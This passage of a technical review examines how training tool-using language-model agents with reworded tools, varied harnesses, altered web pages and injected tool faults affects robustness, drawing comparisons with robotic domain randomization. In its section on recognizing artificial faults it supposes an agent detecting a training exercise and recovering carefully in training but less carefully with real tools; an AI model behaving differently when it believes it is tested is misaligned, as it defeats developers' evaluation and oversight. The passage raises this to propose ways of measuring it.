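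The untrained model lost 29.8 points to the same trap, so ordinary imitation training had made the model worse at paying attention to descriptions. Models that Lv and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning also lost accuracy when names and descriptions changed, but less than the imitation-trained ones. One untested explanation that would reconcile the two studies is that rewording teaches a model to pay attention to descriptions but gives it no practice with unfamiliar ways of making a call.

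*AdaReasoner* (2026), a system that uses tools to answer questions about images, uses a more drastic form of rewording. During training, its developers replace the names of tools and arguments with random ones that give no clue to what a tool does, and they also vary the wording of the descriptions. The model has to rely on the descriptions, so the descriptions have to be complete.

### Different harnesses

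Developers of large models report that varying only the tools during training is not enough to prepare an agent for unfamiliar harnesses. In MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* (2025), a member of the M2 model's team writes that they first expected an agent trained on more tools to cope with unfamiliar ones. Benchmark scores rose, but performance fell sharply when the team moved the model to another harness. The team then built training data that varied every part of an episode: the tools, the system prompt, the user's request, the files and services around the agent, and the tool replies. After that, M2 did better in obscure harnesses than the team expected.

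The account gives no figures and does not compare M2 with a model trained without the variation. MiniMax also changed so many things at once that no one could tell which of them helped. The company has nevertheless continued in this direction. *Forge*, a description of its reinforcement-learning system, reports that it has integrated hundreds of types of harness and thousands of tool-call formats. The company's post on a later model, *M2.1*, notes that tests on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, usually use a single harness and so cannot reveal this weakness.

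The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) provides better evidence. Coding tools such as Cline and OpenCode use different formats for tool calls, and a model trained on only one may write invalid calls in another. The Qwen developers varied the number of formats in the training data while keeping the amount of data and the training method the same. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark, rose with the number of formats, so the extra formats helped with the programming tasks themselves.

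### Redrawn screens

Some agents operate websites by looking at screenshots and clicking, so their interface is the picture of the page. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can still find the right button after a harmless change to the page. They opened saved web pages in an automated browser and either applied a random visual theme and shuffled the buttons, zoomed out to 70%, or shrank the text. The software then located the target again and took a new screenshot. People checked each of the 390 test cases and rejected any in which the target had become ambiguous or the page extremely unrealistic.

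Each case has two instructions. A direct one names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button", while a relational one describes its position, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The table shows how often three models with 7 billion parameters clicked inside the target, in percent:

| Model | Direct, original page | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original page | Relational, 70% zoom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
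| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| GTA1 | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

The paper's headline drop of 27 to 56 points is the difference between direct and relational instructions on unaltered pages. Relational instructions are harder because the model has to work out where things are relative to each other. The drop therefore shows a weakness in spatial reasoning but little about how sensitive the model is to redesigned pages.

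Zooming out lowered performance by three to eight points. New themes and smaller text lowered it by less than three points on average, and only one of the 24 comparisons was statistically significant. But individual outcomes changed much more than the averages did. A new theme with shuffled buttons changed the outcome in 14.9% of cases, with 378 successes becoming failures and 320 failures becoming successes. A redesign can therefore break tasks that an agent used to complete, even if its average performance barely changes.

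Wang and colleagues fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5 on altered pages, using sets of 6,500 and about 25,000 examples, but this did not help. Averaged over both kinds of instruction, the model found the target on unaltered pages in 63.3% of cases before the training and in 61.4% to 63.1% after it. With direct instructions, zooming out lowered accuracy by 5.6 points before the training and by 5.5 to 5.9 points after it.

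The researchers report that training on more data lowered performance, but repetition may be part of the reason. The lowest score came from a model trained for three passes over the large set, while a model trained for one pass over a set of the same size scored 62.9%.

Training on 25,000 ordinary examples from other datasets did not help either, which suggests that the problem lay in the training method. That method, supervised fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA, adjusted only 0.042% of the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues do not claim that other methods would fail. GTA1, which builds on UI-TARS-1.5 with reinforcement learning, does much better on relational instructions, but it also loses accuracy when the page is smaller, and no experiment here shows how to fix that through training.

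### Irrelevant text

Training an agent in one environment often makes it worse in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, studied this loss in four text environments: the household tasks of ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated laboratory SciWorld. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in the others.

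Models kept more of their ability in other environments after training in Sokoban or SciWorld, where observations are long and tasks need many steps. They kept the least after training in ALFWorld, which has the shortest observations, averaging about 1,570 characters compared with about 3,110 in Sokoban. Realism mattered less, since training on Sokoban's abstract puzzles preserved more ability than training on ALFWorld's simulated housework. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so the researchers tested the effect of longer observations directly.

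Half of the training episodes included added text unrelated to the goal. An agent looking for an apple might read that the wall is blue, or that a monitor displays a shopping page. The task, the actions and the reward stayed the same. The table gives the average success rate, in percent, in environments that the model did not train in at this stage. One starting model had already practised briefly in WebShop, and the other had learned from examples in three of the environments.

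| Starting model | Trained in | Before training | After training | After training with irrelevant text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brief practice | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| Brief practice | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| Brief practice | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| Learned from examples | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| Learned from examples | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
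| Learned from examples | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The irrelevant text reduced the damage in all six cases, and success in the training environment changed by no more than about four points. But 14 of the 15 individual scores in other environments were still below those of the starting model. The paper also overstates some of the gains. It reports relative improvements of 33%, 36% and 43% for the first starting model, but the success rates it lists work out to about 20%, 22% and 30%.

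Too little text has no effect, and too much makes the task hard to learn. Liu, Guan and colleagues suggest increasing the amount until success in the training environment drops noticeably. Step-by-step reasoning can matter far more. After ALFWorld training, the second model scored 30.5% in WebShop with reasoning and 1.0% when trained and tested without reasoning.

### Choosing what to vary

Capable models already handle reordered arguments and most new names, much as they handle the noisy text in AgentRobustBench, so these variations are worth little training time. The benchmark's misleading metadata did far more harm, but in that case the names pointed to the wrong tool.

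Newer models also handle actions spread over several calls better. The two largest Qwen3.5 models that Liu, Tan and colleagues tested scored between 75% and 84% on such tasks. But the larger of the two by total size and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model both lost more than 60 points when a merged tool took its arguments in a nested object. The scores of two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, each varied by 32 points between equivalent forms, and were lowest when the models were given the tools of all 12 domains at once.

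Since the difficult forms differ from model to model, a developer should first test the forms that the agent will actually meet. About 100 tasks per form ranked them nearly as well as all 2,748 did. Adding one sentence to the prompt may then be enough. Explaining how to call the merged tool raised Qwen3-4B's success from 36% to 64%, and telling the model to first ask for hidden arguments raised its success from 7% to 52%. A similar explanation added only six percentage points when one action took several calls, so training is easier to justify in that case.

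Developers who control the tools can also adapt them to the model. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) proposes asking a model many times what it would call a tool with a given description, then using the name that most of its answers cluster around. This avoids training, but it doesn't help an agent that must work in other companies' harnesses. For such an agent, the evidence best supports practice with many tool-call formats, and irrelevant text is an easy addition if the training environments cover only a few domains.

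## Do trained agents cope with faults they never met in training?

Developers can look up the tool-call formats of the harnesses their agent will run in, but they cannot list in advance every way a tool will break. Training with faults is therefore much more useful if it also prepares an agent for faults the injector never produced.

Most studies test something easier. NoisyAgent and Bench2Robust test mainly on faults that the agent has practised. An exception is ToolRL-DR, a training method that Zhou and colleagues published together with AgentRobustBench, which leaves runtime errors out of training altogether. To compare the results, it helps to ask what was new in each test. Suppose a developer trains the shop's agent with timeouts and rate limits:

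| What is new in the test | Example | Studies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the tasks | The order lookup times out for a new customer | NoisyAgent, LongCat, Bench2Robust on retail tasks |
| One type of fault in a familiar family | The lookup returns a server error | Only a related experiment on rewritten interfaces |
| A whole family of faults | The lookup returns an old delivery status without any error | ToolRL-DR, and Agent-Reflex in part |
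| The domain | A flight search times out | Bench2Robust on airline, telecom and function-calling tasks |
| The origin of the faults | The tools repeat the failures of a real outage | None of these studies |

The tests get harder roughly from top to bottom. But a new domain is a separate kind of novelty, because the faults can stay the same.

### Familiar faults on new tasks

A test where only the tasks are new can show that training worked, but an agent can pass it by adapting to the fault injector. In Bench2Robust, Chen and colleagues used the same nine faults in training and in the retail tests, at the same rates and with the same limit on consecutive faults. An agent that had only learned to try three times would do as well on the held-out tasks as on the training tasks. The 6.3-point gain from training could therefore reflect either a general skill at recovery or a narrow habit.

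The noisy tests of NoisyAgent look more independent, because they come from a separate benchmark, AgentNoiseBench. But the two sets of noise are very similar. The left column lists the noise that Chen and colleagues used in training, and the right column follows Dong and colleagues' description of the benchmark:

| NoisyAgent's training | AgentNoiseBench |
| --- | --- |
| Tool calls that return errors | Faulty replies |
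| Truncated answers | Incomplete replies |
| Incorrect or inconsistent answers | Misleading or wrong replies |
| Answers with unnecessary detail | Redundant replies |
| Ambiguous users | Ambiguous users |
| Users who change or contradict their wishes | Users who change the subject or contradict themselves |
| Users who add irrelevant information | Users who add irrelevant details |

All seven kinds of training noise in the table have a close counterpart in the test. The benchmark also includes users who test the limits of what the agent will do, which none of the seven covers. The Bench2Robust paper lists the same types of tool error for the training and the test, namely timeouts, server errors, malformed replies, partial data and factual errors. It lists rate limits, authentication errors, changed formats and stale data for neither. The similarity is unsurprising, since eight of the 12 people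 who wrote AgentNoiseBench also wrote NoisyAgent.

Testing still used a different simulated user and grader from training. During training, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct generated the noise and played the user, and a Qwen3-32B model assigned the rewards. During testing, GPT-4.1 played the user and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the results. The gain of about four points over clean training therefore does not depend on the quirks of one simulated user or grader. It is good evidence that agents improve at the kinds of noise they practise, but almost no evidence about other kinds.

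The same benchmark was less familiar to Agent-Reflex, because Dong and colleagues' injector had only replaced tool replies with error messages, never with incomplete or misleading ones. The agent still kept a larger share of its fault-free score on the τ²-bench part than the untrained model did. But the comparison lacks a version trained on working tools, so a general improvement in tool use could explain the difference.

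### Training without any runtime errors

ToolRL-DR builds on ToolRL, a method for teaching tool use with GRPO. Each training example contains a request, a list of tools and the correct call. The model writes a call, and a program awards up to one point for a valid format and up to three for the right tool names and arguments. No tool runs during training, so there are no tool replies for an injector to replace with errors.

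Zhou and colleagues therefore altered only what the model reads before it makes a call. They used 16 types of perturbation in equal shares, which covered noisy text, confusing tools and misleading metadata. Their main model practised on 3,905 altered examples and no clean ones, and a second model practised on an even mixture of altered and clean examples. They then tested both on AgentRobustBench, which takes its tasks from different datasets and includes six runtime errors. The table gives accuracy in percent and the robustness gap in points for four versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct:

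| Training | No error | After a runtime error | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8 | 37.1 | 23.7 |
| Clean examples | 63.8 | 32.3 | 31.5 |
| Altered examples | 64.3 | 41.2 | 23.1 |
| Half altered, half clean | 65.8 | 42.6 | 23.2 |

The gap was 23.7 points before training, 31.5 after clean training, and 23.1 after training with altered examples. Zhou and colleagues report the difference between the two kinds of training as a 27% reduction and call it their most surprising finding. But compared with the gap before training, the method left it almost unchanged.

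The results look slightly better when measured by accuracy. After a runtime error, the model trained on altered examples was 8.9 points more accurate than the clean-trained model. Clean training had lowered accuracy by 4.8 points, so the gain over the untrained model was 4.1 points. Some of that gain may be general skill, because the model trained on altered examples also beat the untrained model by 3.5 points when nothing broke.

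The results for each error show where the repair ends and the improvement begins:

| Error | Untrained | Clean examples | Altered examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Authentication error | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Malformed reply | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Changed data format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

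Training on altered examples did little more than restore the untrained model's accuracy on timeouts, rate limits and authentication errors. It raised accuracy five to ten points above the untrained model's on server errors, malformed replies and changed formats. Most of these figures have a margin of error of five to seven points, so the pattern is only suggestive.

### Is more persistent retrying the reason?

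Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to a habit of retrying more persistently. Their classification of failed answers allows a rough check. Each model gave 1,194 answers, one for every combination of 199 tasks and six errors:

| Answer after the error | Clean examples | Altered examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct call | 386 | 492 |
| Wrong call | 428 | 462 |
| No call | 380 | 240 |

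Failures fell from 808 to 702, a drop of only 13%, because both models fail about 36% of the tasks even without faults.

The model trained on altered examples gave up in 140 fewer cases than the clean-trained model, so it made 954 calls instead of 814. The clean-trained model's calls were correct 47% of the time. At that rate, the 140 extra calls can account for about 66 of the 106 additional successes, or roughly three-fifths. The rest come from higher accuracy, since 52% of the calls by the model trained on altered examples were correct.

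These counts support the explanation but do not show where the persistence came from. The paper gives no such breakdown for the untrained model, which recovered from timeouts almost exactly as often as the model trained on altered examples. Perhaps clean training teaches a model to give up after an error, and training on altered examples merely prevents this.

Results from the model trained on an even mixture give some support to that reading. With misleading metadata, which both of Zhou and colleagues' models were trained on, the gap shrank as the share of altered examples rose, from 45.0 points after clean training to 36.4 after the mixture and 33.1 after altered examples alone. With runtime errors, the mixture worked as well as altered examples alone. If altered examples taught persistence directly, one might expect a larger share of them to teach more of it.

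Differences in training setup or chance could also explain some or all of the 8.4-point difference in the gap. Zhou and colleagues used the clean model released by the ToolRL project and trained each of their own models only once. Their significance tests account for the choice of test cases, but not for random variation between training runs or the selection of a checkpoint. Training a clean model in the same setup, with several runs of each kind of model, would show how much of the difference is due to the data.

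Even if training produces persistence, the benchmark cannot show when persistence does harm, because it accepts a correct repeated call after any error. Rate limits and authentication errors account for 43% of the improvement in accuracy over clean training, but repeating the call immediately is a poor response to both.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a timeout that recurred on up to three calls, which lowered the clean-trained model's accuracy from 47.7% to 14.6%. They report this test only for that model, so it is unclear whether a model trained on altered examples would keep trying long enough, or stop when it should.

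### Holding out misleading metadata

In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues left a different family, misleading metadata, out of one model's training. They trained that model on noisy text and confusing tools, and a second model on all three families, using the same number of examples and training steps for both. The table shows accuracy in percent. In the last two rows, the clean accuracy is the accuracy with misleading metadata plus the reported gap.

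| Training | Misleading metadata | Clean tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.2 | 60.8 |
| Clean examples | 18.8 | 63.8 |
| Noisy text and confusing tools | 23.0 | 61.8 |
| Noisy text, confusing tools and misleading metadata | 30.3 | 64.8 |

The model never practiced on misleading metadata, but it still scored 4.2 points higher on it than the clean-trained model (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.8). That is more than a third of the 11.5-point gain from direct practice. The gain did not come from undoing harm done by clean training, since the clean-trained model already did better than the untrained one. The robustness gap narrowed by 6.2 points, but two of those points came from lower accuracy on clean tasks.

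The held-out family resembles one of the families in training. Confusing tools and misleading metadata both put a wrong tool next to the right one, so a model that reads descriptions more carefully should do better with both. How new a held-out family is depends on how researchers divide faults into families. Runtime errors have less in common with a confusing tool list, so the result on them is more interesting despite its flaws.

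The source of the transfer is not obvious, because training with confusing tools did not make the full ToolRL-DR model better at handling them. The gap for confusing tools was 14.3 points after clean training and 14.7 after training on altered examples. Zhou and colleagues suspect that a 3-billion-parameter model lacks the capacity for those cases.

Transfer was similarly narrow in Liu, Tan and colleagues' experiments on rewritten interfaces, where training helped with closely related forms of a tool but not with new kinds of change.

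A smaller step would be informative for tool faults, but neither ToolRL-DR nor Bench2Robust includes it. A developer could train an agent on eight of Bench2Robust's nine faults, test it on the ninth, and repeat this for each fault. If an agent trained without rate limits handled them as well as one trained with them, a short list of faults would be enough for training. If agents handled unseen explicit faults well but missed stale data, the list would also need silent faults.

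### Familiar faults in new domains

Chen and colleagues' cross-domain tests in Bench2Robust change the tools and tasks instead. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model only on retail tasks, then tested it on airline bookings, telephone support and the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, with faults and the original tools. They also tried adding advice written for the new domain, with its own substitute tools and recovery estimates. The figures are success rates in percent:

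| Domain | Tasks | Untrained | Trained on retail | Untrained, with advice | Trained on retail, with advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 584 | 30.7 | 33.4 | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| Function calling | 200 | 13.5 | 15.0 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.9 |

Without advice, retail training added 2.7 points on airline tasks (about 16 more successes) and 1.5 points on function calling (about three more). On telecom, the trained model completed one more task, a negligible difference. The results come from one training run and one set of tests, and even the airline gain is about the size of its standard error. Still, the trained model did better in all six comparisons, with and without advice, so a small benefit is more likely than none.

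The gains on airline tasks and function calling are smaller than the 6.3 points on retail tasks, partly because faults lowered scores less in those domains. Faults lowered the untrained model's score by about 44 points on retail tasks, 30 on airline tasks and 18 on function calling. If retail training left clean performance unchanged, it recovered about 14% of the loss on retail tasks, 9% on airline tasks and 8% on function calling. The paper does not give the trained model's clean scores in the new domains, so this assumption is untested.

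Telecom was not a useful test of transfer for this model. The untrained version solved only 21.1% of the tasks with working tools and 19.3% with faults, so perfect recovery from faults would have added less than two points. Chen and colleagues sensibly conclude that recovery training does not help with tasks the model cannot do even without faults.

Advice helped more than training in every new domain, as it did in retail. It raised the untrained model's airline score by 5.9 points, more than twice as much as retail training did. The paper's largest cross-domain gain, nine points on airline tasks, came from combining advice and training.

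All these tests used the retail faults, with the same error messages and the same limits on how often a tool could fail. The results therefore suggest that recovery habits do not depend on the shop's tools, but they do not show whether agents can cope with unfamiliar faults.

### Tasks without faults

Practice with faults might also help when nothing breaks. In NoisyAgent, Chen and colleagues argue that agents trained with noise learn to recover from their own errors and resolve ambiguity, which is useful even when tools work. On tests without faults, their scores were one to two points higher than with clean training, and LongCat's rose by about one point.

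The other studies found no clear benefit to clean performance. ToolRL-DR's two models scored 0.5 and 2.0 points above the clean-trained model, but each score has a margin of error of 6.5 points. In Bench2Robust, the smaller model's clean score barely changed. The larger model's score fell from 58.3% to 56.8% without advice and rose from 57.2% to 59.4% with it. Clean performance mostly stayed steady at the noise levels these studies used, so the case for injecting faults depends on how agents perform when tools fail.

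## Where does the comparison with domain randomization break down?

Roboticists also must prepare policies for conditions absent from training, and domain randomization is one of their main methods. Zhou and colleagues apply the idea to tools almost term by term, with noisy text in place of sensor noise, tool errors in place of faulty motors, and distractor tools in place of visual clutter. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026), a position paper that shares two authors with AgentRobustBench, argues that the established remedies from robotics apply to every part of an agent's environment. The robot experiments and the theory behind them support only part of this comparison.

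### How it works on robots

Before each training episode, the software draws new values for properties of the simulator, such as friction, mass, lighting or delay. The policy π then learns to maximize its average return over these draws:

maximize over π: average over μ of R(π, μ)

Here μ stands for the drawn values and R for the total reward of an episode. The robot needs no practice in the real world.

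In *CAD2RL*, Sadeghi and Levine (2016) trained a drone to avoid collisions in nine simulated hallways with random textures, lights and furniture. In a real university building it flew 164 metres with six collisions, while a simpler controller had 13 over about the same distance. Both controllers had learned in the randomized simulator, so this result does not measure the value of randomization, but a second test does. For that test, Sadeghi and Levine trained networks to mark the open space in 620 real photographs of hallways. The network trained on random textures did better than those trained on fixed textures, and better than one trained on a realistic 3D model of one of the buildings in the photographs.

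*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) describes a network that finds an object on a table from a single camera image. It learned from crude simulated images with random colours, camera positions and up to ten irrelevant objects. On real images it was accurate to about 1.5 cm, and a robot using its estimates picked up the object in 38 of 40 attempts.

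Physical behaviour can vary as well as appearance. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while 95 properties of the simulator varied. Most, such as the masses of the arm's parts and the friction of the puck, stayed fixed for an episode. Sensor noise and the delay between actions changed at every step. The table compares policies in the randomized simulator and on the real arm:

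| Training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No randomization, no memory | 51% | 0% | 10 |
| Randomization, no memory | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Randomization, last eight states and actions as input | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Randomization, learned memory | 91% | 89% | 28 |

The first two policies differ only in randomization, and the gap between 0 successes in 10 trials and 8 in 12 is unlikely to be chance. The advantage of memory is less certain because the evidence for it comes from few trials. Success also depended on what was varied. The best policy's success rate on the real arm fell from 89% to 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and to 25% without sensor noise.

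### Ignoring a difference or adapting to it

Randomization can teach a model to ignore a property or to respond to it. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) describes how a model learns to ignore one. An image depends on relevant factors, such as an object's position, and irrelevant ones, such as its texture. Training minimizes the average error over many random textures, so if the correct answer never depends on the texture, the network learns to disregard it. Tobin's object detector works this way.

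Peng's robot arm has to push a slippery puck differently from a sticky one. The policy does not receive the friction value, so it has to infer friction from how the puck has moved so far, and memory should help it do that.

For a tool-using agent, new names, reworded descriptions and irrelevant text are mostly like randomized textures, since they don't change the correct action. Faults are more like randomized friction, because the agent has to notice that a tool is broken and change what it does. Results from randomized images therefore support fault injection less strongly than results from randomized physics.

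### What the theory guarantees

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, worked out when the method should succeed. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds and assume that training has found the policy with the best average return over all of them. They then measure how much reward this policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy for that world:

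Gap(π) = V(best policy, real world) − V(π, real world)

The main result depends on three conditions:

- The real world is one of the M simulated worlds.
- The policy can use everything it has seen so far in the episode.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent.

For an episode of H steps, the gap is then at most of the order of

D × √(M³ × H × log(MH))

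The total loss grows slightly faster than the square root of the episode's length, H, so the loss per step shrinks towards zero as episodes get longer. Intuitively, the agent can spend some early steps finding out which world it is in and then act accordingly. If every pair of worlds clearly differs in the effect of at least one action, the loss grows more slowly, with the cube of log H. In general, though, no policy can guarantee a loss below the order of √(DMH).

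Friction can take infinitely many values, so the simulator will never draw the real one exactly. For such cases Chen, Hu and colleagues add a smoothness condition. The policy must earn similar rewards in similar worlds, and the simulator must have a reasonable chance of drawing a world close to the real one.

The formula explains how randomization can work, but it is of little use for episodes of ordinary length. The loss can never exceed H, the highest possible reward. With only ten worlds, and with D and the unstated constant both equal to 1, the formula gives a figure below H only for episodes longer than about 12,000 steps. The real arm had 200 steps per trial, and a customer-service agent may make 20 calls. The formula's conditions are therefore more useful for the comparison than the size of its guarantee.

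### Discrete faults and their combinations

Physical parameters such as friction vary continuously, while tool faults come in separate types. A policy that works at friction values of 0.5 and 0.7 will probably work at 0.6, but there is nothing halfway between a timeout and a renamed field. This difference matters more than the number of things that can vary, which isn't necessarily larger for tools. The puck experiment varied 95 properties, while Bench2Robust has nine types of fault.

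A fault can also change the meaning of a request. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the injector changes one argument of the agent's first call before the tool runs, replacing London with Manchester, one patient's identifier with another's, or a drug with a related one. The tool accepts all of these values, so the agent can notice the change only from the reply. The wrong patient's record describes a different person rather than adding slight noise to the right record, and no numerical range captures how much harm the substitution could do.

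Robots also train on combinations, since the simulator draws all 95 values at once. For an agent that uses tools, however, a second fault can suddenly change the right response, for example by removing the only substitute for a failed tool. The 1,440 single faults counted earlier form roughly one million pairs. Replacing the single faults with these pairs would raise the upper limit on the gap about 19,000-fold and the unavoidable worst-case loss about 27-fold.

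These figures are too pessimistic because they count every fault as a separate world. A timeout on one tool resembles a timeout on another, and a language model can recognize that two differently worded errors mean the same thing. Bench2Robust's small gains in new domains are weak evidence for this view.

An experiment by Tobin and colleagues suggests a better test. Their detector, trained on 10,000 images, was markedly less accurate on real images when the training images contained fewer than 1,000 different textures. A developer could similarly train agents on one, two, four or eight types of fault, with the same number of faulty episodes each time, and test them on a ninth type. If performance improved steadily with the number of types, that would suggest that variety helps with faults as it does with textures. So far, the claim that discreteness limits transfer is supported by argument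 but not by direct measurement.

### Changes that no range contains

The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, so Peng and colleagues could choose a range of 0.1 to 0.4 kg and be confident it contained the true value. Developers can't set a comparable range for next year's changes to an API, the interface through which programs call a service. A payment provider might start expressing amounts in cents instead of dollars, or require a second approval for refunds.

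Robots have still coped with things their simulators did not contain. The arm succeeded in 91% of trials with a packet of crisps attached to the bottom of the puck. Another detector, trained to find a can of meat among geometric shapes, guided the robot to the can among unfamiliar food items in nine of ten trials. The drone climbed the first half of a staircase before reaching its safety limit on altitude.

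The simulator may have covered the effects of these changes without covering their causes. The packet, for example, reduced friction, perhaps to a value within the training range. The same could be true of tools. Many causes lead to the same timeout or missing field, so an agent that has practised handling those effects does not need to have met every cause.

That reply works less well for changes that give no sign of trouble. The drone crashed into a reflective glass door because the reflection looked like more hallway and no such door had appeared in training. A switch from dollars to cents could mislead an agent in the same way, since every response would look normal. Tobin and colleagues measured the effect of leaving out a whole category of variation. When they removed irrelevant objects from the training images, the average error in cluttered real scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm, but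 it barely changed when the object was alone.

For tools, the nearest measurement is ToolRL-DR's partial transfer to runtime errors, and much of that transfer only undid the harm from clean training. A stronger test would freeze the agent and its injector, then test the agent on interface changes that providers announce later. It should score changes that cause an error separately from changes that alter the meaning of a reply without causing an error, because success on the first kind is weak evidence of success on the second.

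### Can one policy suit every fault?

An agent should retry after a brief outage, find a substitute for a tool that no longer works, and stop when it meets a refusal. Critics might worry that training for the best average result would produce a compromise that suits none of these cases.

The simple form of this objection is mistaken. Training averages rewards across episodes and does not blend the actions within them. One policy can retry once, switch to a substitute if that fails, and stop if the substitute fails too. It can also respond differently to a refusal and a timeout. Peng's arm likewise adapts to what it has observed, and a language model usually has the memory to do this because the whole episode is in its context.

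The objection does apply when the agent must make an irreversible choice before it knows which world it is in. Chen, Hu and colleagues prove this with an example that resembles a row of identical doors. One door leads to a reward at every later step, the others lead to nothing, and the agent can never go back. Even the best policy has to guess, so its loss grows in proportion to the length of the episode. An agent whose payment times out is in a similar position if it has no idempotency key and no way to check the charge.

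A rare world can also cause trouble if the agent has to give up reward to find it. In another of their examples, a safe action earns 0.5 per step in every world. The alternative earns 1 in one world and less than 0.25 in the others. If there are enough worlds, the policy with the best average reward never tries the alternative, so an agent following it never finds out when it is in the exceptional world.

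Checking a tool's reply against a second source raises the same problem. Suppose a check reduces the reward by 0.02 and prevents a loss of 1 if the reply is wrong. Checking raises the expected reward only if more than 2% of replies are wrong. Training with Bench2Robust's 14% rate of silent faults would favour checking, but training at a rate of 0.5% would discourage it. Skipping the check may be sensible for film recommendations but dangerous for drug doses. The designer has to make the reward reflect the real harm of an error, because frequent faults in training cannot substitute for this at every possible fault rate.

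Evidence about a fault may also arrive too late. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that a later tool call may contradict an injected error in time, after the error has influenced the agent's work, or never. A robot arm can learn something about a puck's friction every time it pushes the puck, but an agent can't learn that a tool is broken until it calls the tool. In Kraishan's experiment, missing tools and renamed parameters took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials, even though he chose the affected tools from the known correct solution. When these faults did take effect, they did so at a median of step five, and the median correct solution had only seven calls.

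There is little direct evidence on how well trained agents infer the state of their tools, since the rise in Bench2Robust's handovers may include unjustified ones. An informative test would call for the same tool twice in an episode, with the same error message for every failure. The second time, the agent should go straight to a substitute if the tool kept failing through several early attempts, but use the tool again if it recovered on the first retry. An agent that follows the same sequence in both cases has learned a routine without inferring anything about the tool.

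### Knowledge from pretraining

Peng's policies started with random weights, so everything they learned about friction came from the simulator. A language model has already been trained on manuals and forum posts about timeouts. It could therefore need much less fault training, which might mainly bring out skills it already has.

With enough simulated images, the object detector did almost as well starting from random weights as it did after pretraining on real photographs. The pretrained network was already fairly accurate with 5,000 simulated images, so pretraining reduced the amount of data needed, but it did not replace randomization.

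Language-model agents partly follow the same pattern. Noisy text lowers their performance only slightly, and in Bench2Robust, adding written advice to the untrained model's prompt helped more than training did. But training still added a few points when the advice was already in the prompt, so knowing about faults does not guarantee good decisions.

Training can also make pretrained skills worse, as clean training did to error recovery in ToolRL-DR's comparison. The arm experiment had no counterpart to this. Varied data does not always help, and the altered web pages of Wang and colleagues brought no gain. A developer could measure recovery after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 faulty episodes. If most of the gain came in the first few hundred, the training would probably be bringing out existing knowledge.

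### Recognizing artificial faults

Peng and colleagues note that policies tend to exploit quirks of a simulator and learn behaviour that is impossible in reality. Randomization makes this harder but does not eliminate it. Tobin's detector was still more accurate on simulated images, with an error of 0.3 to 0.5 cm, than on real ones, where the error was about 1.5 cm.

An agent can also learn the quirks of a fault injector. Zhou and colleagues test agents with errors that have fixed wording, such as "Tool execution timed out". If training used the same design, and a particular sentence always meant that the call had not taken effect and a retry was safe, the agent could learn to react to the sentence. A real server might instead return a web page with the code 504, or nothing at all, and the agent might not react as it had learned to.

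A language model could also recognize that it is in a training exercise. It may have read about fault injection, and four unrelated failures in ten tool calls would be a strong hint. It might then recover carefully in training but less carefully with real tools, or take risks in training because it expects no real harm. A policy that controls a robot arm has no concept of an exercise, so robotics offers little guidance here. A brief search found no study that measures whether agents recognize injected tool faults, so this concern remains hypothetical.

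Recognizing an injected fault does no harm if the agent responds to it as it would to a real one. Some injected error messages are also realistic, because many real services use the same libraries and return the same standard errors. Developers can reduce the risk that the agent learns to tell injected faults from real ones by taking messages from real logs and varying their wording, position and format.

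To measure reliance on wording, a developer could keep the faults the same and change only their messages. Suppose the trained agent recovers from 40% of faults with the familiar messages and 28% with new ones, while the untrained agent recovers from 20% and 19%. The gain from training would shrink from 20 points to nine, so more than half of it would depend on the wording. To test whether the agent recognizes injected faults as an exercise, a developer could ask it to distinguish them from real failures. The developer would also need to check whether the agent behaves differently when it calls a failure real than when it calls one artificial, because it could guess accurately without acting on its guesses.

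### Which parts hold

The comparison is strongest where the right action stays the same and weakest where a fault changes the meaning of a reply or makes a mistake permanent:

| Idea from robotics | Does it hold for tool faults? | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation teaches a model to ignore irrelevant details | Often, for familiar kinds of interface change | Measured, with mixed results |
| Memory lets one policy adapt to different conditions | Probably, if evidence arrives in time | Measured on a robot arm with few trials, argued for agents |
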